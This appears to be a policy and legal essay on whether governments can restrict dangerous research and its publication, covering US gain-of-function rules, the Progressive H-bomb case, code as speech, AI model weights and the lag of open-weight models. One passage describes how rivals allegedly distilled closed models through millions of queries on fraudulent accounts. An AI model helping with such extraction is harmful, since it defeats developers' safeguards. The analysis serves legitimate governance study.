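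Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. Zimmer and Mueller (2024), in the *New York Times*, reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024), said the administration had made only "modest changes" and had failed to control potentially dangerous work.

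### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the order directed the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days. In the meantime, agencies were to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern, or in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States.

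NIH stopped accepting new proposals for such research two days later. In June, NIH (2025) extended the terminations and suspensions to collaborations that it supported without funding. The measures restricted the research itself and did not require anyone to withhold a paper.

Some researchers welcomed the order, but several experts thought its wording was so broad that it could stop useful studies that were not especially risky, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The White House then missed its deadline for a replacement policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The policy came out almost eleven months late, so a suspension meant to last about four months went on for more than a year.

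### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules)
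2. disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. making an agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent

The ban covers an experiment if it seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include harm from what people learn, called an information hazard. The government can therefore refuse to fund an experiment partly because publishing its results would be dangerous.

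The seven outcomes are nearly the same as in 2012, when they led to a review for only 15 agents. In 2017 they called for "extra care" from the HHS panel. Now they define what the government won't fund, for any agent that can cause harm. The 2012 list covered disrupting immunity only if there was no clinical or agricultural justification. The new list omits that qualification, though under a footnote, officials should weigh the benefit of medical countermeasures against the harm.

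The policy sorts research into four categories:

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | None |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes | Only after an independent body reviews it to make sure it won't cross into the prohibited category |
| Research in a country of concern, or by an institution or individual of concern outside the United States | None |
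| Other international research that could pose a threat, in countries with inadequate oversight | Only after officials assess the threat and the institution's ability to manage it |

The boundary between the first two categories is the hardest part to apply. Work is prohibited if it carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and reviewable if experts would expect it to produce one with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no number for either. Under its definition, the safety plan for reviewable work is not a plan to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research", which seems to contradict the policy's permission to fund potential DGOF research. ASM calls the distinction ambiguous. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

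### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

A scientist who wants federal money must first state in writing whether the proposed work meets either gain-of-function definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess its risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and committee then write a full assessment and a plan to modify the experiment so it stays out of the prohibited category.

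These go to a single government-wide review body. Its members include specialists in biosafety, medicine, ethics, national security and law enforcement, and none may have a conflict of interest. The body has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 for emergencies and urgent security work, and the funding agency makes the final decision. Each year the body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered.

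This answers part of a complaint from 2012, when NIH both funded the H5N1 experiments and managed the board that judged them. The new reviewers don't belong to the agency that wants to fund the project, and they review it before work begins. But the funding agencies jointly set up the review body, so its independence will depend on whom they appoint and how freely those people can reject projects.

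If ongoing work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If the work is not recognised and reported, the scientist or institution can lose current federal funding and, for up to five years, eligibility for life sciences funding. The government can also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. Award recipients must agree that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a university that knowingly makes a false certification could face a fraud case.

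A cautious university will probably abandon some permissible projects rather than take that chance. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told the reporter who also interviewed Lipsitch that she thought the policy was intended to chill infectious disease research generally. That intention is hard to establish, but the suspensions are some evidence of a chilling effect. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report republished on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an odd focus for a policy meant to prevent pandemics.

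### The reverse of December 2011

In December 2011 the government tried to keep the H5N1 methods from being published but did not restrict the experiments. In 2026 it refused to fund such experiments but only suggested that journals "should consider" review procedures for potential gain-of-function manuscripts and that editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's page on the policy, adds that officials do not intend the policy to impede researchers' ability to publish basic or applied research.

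The policy still places some controls on what scientists share. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. A safety plan for reviewable work can also require scientists to warn a journal before submitting a manuscript, or to manage information in other ways. The agency can make those requirements a condition of the grant, but the policy leaves journals free to publish what they receive.

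Experiments like Fouchier's would almost certainly fall under the ban, because he set out to make a dangerous virus spread between mammals. NIH could not fund them today. But if he repeated them with Dutch money, the American policy would not stop *Science* from publishing the results.

### Private money, computers and deadlines

The government concedes in a footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all American entities from conducting or funding such research. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has passed no general law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties. The partial exception is a programme that regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain dangerous agents. Federal rules otherwise mostly do not cover private research.

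A university that receives federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research and report privately funded gain-of-function work each year. The policy strongly encourages the university to prevent dangerous gain-of-function work but does not directly forbid such work. It only encourages companies with no federal money to follow similar rules, and warns that ignoring them may hurt their chances of federal funding later. That warning gives a company almost no reason to comply unless it hopes for government contracts.

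The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. This exemption makes sense for preventing accidents, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but less sense for preventing misuse, because a published design might help someone else build the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor work combining biology and AI.

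Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body, and until 17 November to publish lists of entities of concern and issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days in one place and 180 in another, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) committed the agency to issuing its guidance within 120.

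NIH had apparently not published its guidance by 16 November, the day before the deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to that day, still had the policy on its watchlist and showed no guidance from NIH. The projects that NIH had flagged remained paused, because the suspension ends only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. The ban on funding was therefore working before the system for approving permissible research was, and scientists with borderline projects were held up as a result.

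Another part of the 2025 order has moved faster. On 5 November the White House issued new rules on synthetic DNA and RNA, which CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) summarises. Federally funded laboratories will have to buy from suppliers that verify their customers, and orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence) will have to be screened for dangerous material. NIH published guidance eight days later, and the first purchasing deadline is in July 2027. The rules control a material that a dangerous project may need, regardless of what research the buyer has read.

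### Why control moved from sharing to doing

The failure of redaction explains the move to earlier review better than it explains the ban. The H5N1 dispute gave officials good reason to make decisions before anyone had results, but their 2013 funding framework covered only one virus and still allowed the research. Even the 2012 policy kept redaction as an option, despite the trouble officials were having with it.

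Laboratory accidents changed the purpose of the rules. Officials now worried about a virus escaping, and controlling publication could not be the main way to prevent that. The 2014 pause followed the accidents within months, and the government cited them as a reason for it.

COVID-19 made the risk politically hard to ignore, although nobody has settled whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. The argument for stricter rules did not depend on the answer, because a laboratory accident could cause a future pandemic whatever the origin of COVID-19. McMorris Rodgers began her criticism of the 2024 policy with the words "Regardless of the origins". But suspicion of the Wuhan laboratory probably helps explain why the newest policy focuses so heavily on foreign research.

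The Obama administration imposed the pause, the first Trump administration replaced it with case-by-case review, the Biden administration widened the review, and the second Trump administration imposed the ban. Party alone can't explain these changes, since Trump's two administrations moved in opposite directions. The pandemic came between their decisions, and it also made the subject far more partisan.

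The government could also restrict the research more easily than its publication. It funds much of the research and can withhold the money, but it doesn't own the journals, and an order forbidding a paper would raise constitutional problems. Withholding money doesn't stop privately funded work, however. The 2026 policy can't stop private laboratories, and a similar policy couldn't stop AI companies that train models with their own funds, so a ban on dangerous AI research would need a statute from the start. The argument from accidents would support such a ban only if a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it, which a later section considers.

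## Whether a government may forbid publication of privately made findings

In American law, a ban on publishing dangerous research may be harder to defend than a ban on the research itself, though people who would restrict only publication tend to see that as the milder policy. The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and describing a finding in print is plainly speech. Growing a virus or enriching uranium mostly isn't, so a law against doing those things would probably face a weaker challenge than a law against writing about them.

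The government can avoid much of this problem by attaching conditions to grants or by having contractors sign secrecy agreements that limit their freedom to publish. The hard case is someone who made the finding privately, signed nothing and wants to publish it. Stopping that person before publication is a prior restraint, and Mark and Scher note that courts presume such restraints unlawful, even when the government invokes national security. They find only one case in which a court directly considered whether the born-secret rule could justify a prior restraint.

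### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-leaning political monthly in Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on government secrecy. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and visiting weapons plants and museums, then wrote an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors wanted to dispel the mystique around the bomb, which they believed kept the public out of the debate about the arms race.

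In February 1979 the magazine sent a draft to four physicists, who later told the story in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). They found that it contained serious errors and none of the numbers a designer would need. A few of its ideas were new to them, but they thought any competent physicist could work these out. A country starting from the article would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. Most of them thought publication would do no harm, but George Stanford worried that making the bomb less mysterious might prompt someone to begin work on one. The physicists were qualified to judge the draft but were not neutral, since they went on to help the magazine in court.

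Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who tried and failed to persuade the editors not to print it, then gave it to the Energy Department. The editors also sent the department their final version to check the facts. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part so the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

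Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government answered that some of it had never appeared in print. It also invoked the born-secret doctrine in its broadest form, arguing that even public facts could become secret once someone had collected and combined them.

The case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, who temporarily stopped publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But it contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that they were not public. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and build a hydrogen bomb sooner.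 He pointed out that only five countries had one, 26 years after the first American test, and took this as a sign that the ideas were harder to find than the magazine claimed, though the large industry he said a bomb required could explain the number just as well.

The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in that case had said the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren held that the government had met this test. He wrote that the Pentagon Papers were historical and that officials had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. The "most vital difference" between the cases, in his view, was that Congress had passed a statute against disclosing Restricted Data. He compared Morland's article to a wartime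 report of troop movements, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government might suppress.

Warren was open about how unsure he was. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe press freedom, but someone could later correct that error, whereas wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This reasoning is understandable in a judge, but it weakens the test a great deal. The evidence before Warren was that the article could speed up, by an unknown amount, a weapons programme that would take a country years. He made the harm immediate by treating the acceleration itself as the injury. On this reasoning, a small chance of contributing to a large enough catastrophe would justify suppressing almost anything, and a government could make the same argument about a pathogen or an AI model.

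Warren would have preferred not to rule. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle, and warned that similar disputes might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered to appoint five mediators with security clearances, including weapons scientists and people from the media, to review the disputed passages. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not reach an agreement, and the injunction took effect.

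Others then made the secret public. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, seven newspapers printed the classified letter from Argonne physicists to Senator John Glenn, which identified published sources that revealed the secret. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, which one newspaper published and others threatened to publish. The government dropped its case before the appeals court ruled, the court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979.

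### A ruling that nobody reviewed

The case shows that a sufficiently alarmed judge would stop a magazine from printing what a private writer had worked out, but it does not establish that the born-secret rule is constitutional. The government had to show only that it was reasonably likely to win later to get a preliminary injunction, and no higher court examined Warren's reasoning. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says his opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classification, but it doesn't bind other courts.

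Warren's opinion also helps the government less where Congress has not acted. No statute made the H5N1 methods secret in 2011, and AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Warren did add that harm this serious would have justified an injunction even without a statute. If other judges agreed, the government could seek an injunction against any sufficiently alarming manuscript, but that part of the opinion is as untested as the rest.

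Officials also have reasons to avoid a test in court. Mark and Scher explain that a trial over a secret can force the government to confirm it or reveal more, so agencies often deal with leaks through internal sanctions. A version of this problem arose in the *Progressive* case. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, the government classified his answer and did not let the defendants read it.

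The injunction barred Morland and the magazine from disclosing the restricted parts of the article, but it did not restrict research. Morland could keep asking questions and trying to work out how bombs are built. The order could not bind Hansen or anyone else who had reached the same answer.

### Encryption and code as speech

In the 1990s the dispute moved from articles to software. American export rules treated encryption programs, which scramble messages to keep them private, much like weapons, so sending one abroad required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused him permission to share its source code or the academic paper that described it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

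Bernstein could not publish his algorithm openly without also publishing it to foreigners, so the export licence rules applied to open publication. He argued that they kept him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or posting it in online discussions. In effect, they required him to get an official's approval before speaking.

A district court agreed, holding that both the paper and the source code were speech. It also suggested that object code, which only a machine can run, was a protected language. The government appealed, arguing that it was regulating what the program did, not what Bernstein was saying. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument as applied to source code, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations. The panel declined to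 rule on object code.

Then the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the court ruled, the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work. The most famous decision holding that code can be speech therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

Two later decisions are binding only in their own regions, and the Supreme Court has never decided when software is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was also protected, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at the program's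 function.

"Code is speech" is a poor summary of the law. Rozenshtein reads *Bernstein* as showing only that something can be speech even though it is code. He cites the law professor Orin Kerr, who objected to *Junger* that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to someone, and that if this makes the padlock speech, then everything is speech. Courts have often let the government regulate software because of what it does. Mark and Scher report that in 2008 a federal judge in Arizona upheld an indictment for illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, despite the defendant's argument that code is speech.

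A case about guns has made this distinction clearer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In 2018, New Jersey passed a law against distributing such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. In February 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit. In *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the court accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company's files ranged from plain text about gun laws to designs ready for a printer, and its complaint did not give enough facts for the court to tell which of them expressed anything. The company had declined the trial court's invitation to add those facts.

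Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the decision improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, depending on how expressive a judge finds the code. An AI company relying on the decision to protect model weights would have to explain what a file of numbers expresses and to whom.

### Whether anyone is speaking through a weights file

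Mark and Scher think an AI developer's algorithms are probably speech and its weights probably aren't. Engineers write the programs that train and run a model, discuss them with each other and learn similar ones in graduate courses. Nobody writes the weights, and nobody can read them. They are instructions to a machine, which makes them more like object code than like Snuffle's source code. This comparison supports their view less than they suggest, because the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on object code.

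Other lawyers have reached the same conclusion. Rozenshtein argues that even a skilled engineer could not tell what weights mean by looking at them, without running the model or analysing it with other software. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which he wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield for Lawfare, compares a law restricting weights for what they enable to a ban on fires during a drought, which is not an attack on speech even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) treats releasing weights as conduct, not speech. Lawyers use "conduct" for any act that isn't expressive, so on this view handing over a weights file counts as conduct in court even though it is dissemination in the ordinary sense.

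If they are right, free-speech law fits AI better than it fitted bird flu. The H5N1 papers were entirely speech, so officials could not withhold the method without withholding words. An AI company could publish a paper on how it trained a model while the government restricted only the weights. The government would have a much harder time keeping the training methods secret too.

The best argument on the other side reverses this division. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, treats the algorithms as instructions, which courts protect only moderately, and a language model's weights as a record of an enormous body of human speech. People choose what that body includes and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech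 is itself expressive, and Paradis sees no reason this should change when the compilation is in a model.

He also has a good answer to the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the marks on a CD either, but the government can't ban a song just because it takes a machine to play it. The choices that go into a model also affect its output. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, and Chinese officials inspect training data because they care which ideas a model will express. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, bases a similar argument on companies' choice of data and guardrails, and adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source.

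The CD argument seems right, but it only shows that unreadability alone can't settle the question. A CD plays back the song someone recorded, whereas a language model will write on almost any subject and take almost any side, including views its developers have never considered or would reject. The developers do curate the model, but it is hard to say what their message is. And a rule against releasing models that can help someone make a biological weapon would leave nearly all of a company's editorial choices unrestricted.

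The argument also does not sort models by danger. Paradis limits it to language models, and assumes that a model trained on protein folding gets only whatever protection scientific data gets. A tool for designing biological agents might then have a weaker claim to protection than a chatbot, which may suit a regulator.

Paradis thinks laws on the size or development of language models should also face strict scrutiny, meaning that the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. If he is right, a limit on training a large model would be as hard to defend as a limit on releasing it, so banning the work would not avoid the problem. He thinks regulation would still be possible, since laws can survive strict scrutiny in national security cases.

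Even people who deny that weights are speech allow some exceptions. Rozenshtein compares users of a model to players of a video game, who may have a right to play it even if the file itself expresses nothing. He adds that most users can exercise that right through hosted access. Someone might also post weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the law might still stand. Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech in themselves, though weaker limits still apply when the government regulates a tool that people use for speech.

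### A licence with safeguards

The kind of restraint may matter more than the status of weights. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, which forbids publication, from an administrative one, which requires a licence before publication. Classifying AI research and enforcing the secrecy would be a classic restraint, so the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that it could, because judges had seen what a nuclear bomb does but had no similar demonstration for AI.

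A licence to release a model would have a better chance. When a licence affects speech, they write, the law must:

1. set clear standards for approving or refusing it
2. require a prompt decision
3. let the applicant go to court
4. put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government

If the rule covers only the time, place and manner of speech, and not its content, the government doesn't need these safeguards and would have to show only that the rule substantially serves an important interest. Safety tests for AI might not qualify for this lower standard. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a weapon is about what the model says, so a court could treat it as a rule about content and apply strict scrutiny.

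Mark and Scher think some rules could pass even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in subjects such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Helping terrorists make a biological weapon is similar enough that the government could rely on that case. The danger that people lose control of an AI system is further away, and a judge might find it too abstract. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the project page, describes the analysis as a starting point for future work.

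Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems prudent, because if a court later decided that weights are speech, a licensing law with the right safeguards might survive. One that gave officials unlimited discretion would probably be struck down, perhaps just when the government most needed it.

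But the insurance has drawbacks. Testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities may take longer than a court would call prompt, and a developer that won permission because the agency missed its deadline could release the weights irreversibly. The government would also have to prove that the model is dangerous when the developer knows far more about it, so the law would need to give officials access to the model before any release. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models after a series of Supreme Court rulings.

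### The case that would settle it

The Supreme Court might address part of this question in the gun-file dispute. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026 (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its August petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the justices whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expression. The next month the Court told New Jersey's attorney general to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), which does not commit the justices to taking the case. The petition also raises a dispute about which court should have heard the case, and the justices could decide that question without ruling on code.

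A win for the company would help AI developers, but they would still have to persuade a judge that weights communicate something. If the Supreme Court adopted the Third Circuit's test, most weights would probably fail it unless a court accepted Paradis's argument about curation.

The Supreme Court would need a case about weights to settle the matter. The clearest case would involve a developer that trained a model with its own money and was refused permission to release the weights, with evidence in the record of what the model could do. A licence refusal under export controls on AI models, which a later section covers, could produce such a case. The Court would have to decide whether releasing weights is speech and, if it is, whether the government may refuse a licence because harm is likely or must prove that the harm would be direct and immediate.

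What the government must prove matters more than whether weights are speech. If a careful licensing system is lawful even for speech, Congress can regulate the release of weights in either case. If weights are speech and the government must meet the Pentagon Papers test every time, it will seldom be able to stop a release. Officials who feared a model would then have a strong reason to try to prevent its training instead.

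## Whether withheld knowledge stays withheld

Even if a court upholds a restriction, the knowledge may get out. Someone can leak or steal it, another group can discover it independently, or someone can work it out from public material, as Howard Morland did with the hydrogen bomb. Clearances and locked rooms help against theft but don't prevent rediscovery, which depends on how good the other scientists are and how hard they try. Most technical secrets get out eventually, so a restriction's value depends on how long it delays that and whether anyone uses the time.

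The two H5N1 papers came out about seven and eight months after the government's advisers first read them. The delay achieved little, because most of the laboratories that might have used the time to prepare could not see the methods either. Nuclear secrecy lasted longer, and it is easier to see how it failed.

### The physicists' silence, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission results out of print had no official backing. According to Quist, an admiral observing a meeting of the US government's uranium committee in April 1940 suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

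Voluntary silence works only if nearly everyone takes part. In 1939 most American and British physicists in the field were willing to let journals hold back their papers, but some Americans saw no need, and Szilard failed to persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to join. That April the group published its finding that splitting a uranium atom releases several neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. Within days, German physicists wrote to government ministries about uranium.

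By mid-1940 the scientists had held back at least two important papers. In one, Louis Turner of Princeton described how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Quist thinks publishing it might have led German scientists to a different and perhaps easier route to a bomb. But in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium. That summer Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist in Berlin, worked out without Turner's paper that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for a bomb.

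The other was the graphite paper, which is the better evidence that silence helped. Walther Bothe made the discouraging German measurement in Heidelberg, and the American figure might have corrected it.

Not all historians accept that silence misled the German programme. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement. Army officials then decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, given that Norway could supply heavy water. If so, at least some Germans already knew the main thing the American paper would have taught them, and the choice was mostly about money. The paper might still have mattered, because proof that pure graphite worked could have justified the expense, but the claim that silence misled the Germans is only a reasonable guess.

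A halt in publication can also reveal that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

### Klaus Fuchs and the gaps between bombs

Much stricter secrecy did not protect the Manhattan Project from theft. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing information to the Soviet Union. The British vetted him, the Americans accepted their word, and in 1944 he went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1945 he gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950, months after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy.

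The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, so spying saved perhaps two or three years. In 1951 it tested a better bomb of its own design, which supports his estimate.

The American government also revealed a good deal itself. Dropping the bomb on Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible. Within a week the government published an official history, the Smyth Report, which described in general terms the methods used to produce the bomb's material.

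Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964, between seven and 19 years after the United States. Britain's case suggests that secrecy was not the main reason for these long intervals. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and one of them, William Penney, led the British bomb project after Congress ended the collaboration in 1946. Britain knew far more at the start than most countries ever would, yet it finished three years after the Soviet Union. Money, political priority and the supply of plutonium probably explain more of Britain's delay than missing knowledge does. The next section covers how much the control of materials contributed.

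### How far behind open-weight models are

For AI, the intervals are in months. When a company keeps its best model's weights to itself, people who want a model they can download must wait for an equally good open-weight model. This lag is a rough measure of how long withholding delays them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models had similar lags on the day their weights were released, from 71 days for Meta's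 Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

Other general measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months.

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If so, the time between the first model with a given ability and the first downloadable one is longer still.

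The lag is also longer in cybersecurity, where the danger from open weights is more immediate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, which placed it between closed models released in March and April. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

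That summer, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking overall, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025, and by Epoch's measurements that lag had grown slightly by the following May.

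Even if nobody steals a company's weights file, another company can build an equivalent model and give it away. Such releases are routine in AI, whereas no country has ever given finished nuclear weapons to anyone who asked. Each release gives access to everyone with the hardware to run the model. People without that hardware wait longer, until smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the best AI.

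### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can also learn from a closed model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

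In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It describes resellers that hide where requests come from and says distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

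Distillation almost certainly happens on a large scale, but people disagree about how much it contributes to any one model. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling a closed model to make Kimi K3, researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic competes with these companies and the agencies want to protect an American lead, so both have reasons to emphasise copying, while a company accused of copying has equally good reasons to play it down.

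Distillation may also fail to copy some abilities. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible because a copier can learn only from the answers a model gives, and closed models refuse many requests for attack code. If that is the reason, a developer's refusals protect against copying as well as misuse.

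Distillation is hard to prevent under hosted access, because each answer reveals a little about the model and the developer can't stop answering without giving up its business. Closing suspicious accounts only makes copying slower and more expensive.

### A model of who has to wait

Delay helps only if it falls on the right people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this. A laboratory has a dual-use AI model and can keep it behind hosted or gated access, give selected defenders a head start before releasing it, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with almost none. The model has three groups of users:

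- sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or organised criminals, who can seek out a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model
- opportunistic adversaries, who mostly use whatever is easy to get
- defenders spread across many organisations, such as people who maintain open-source software

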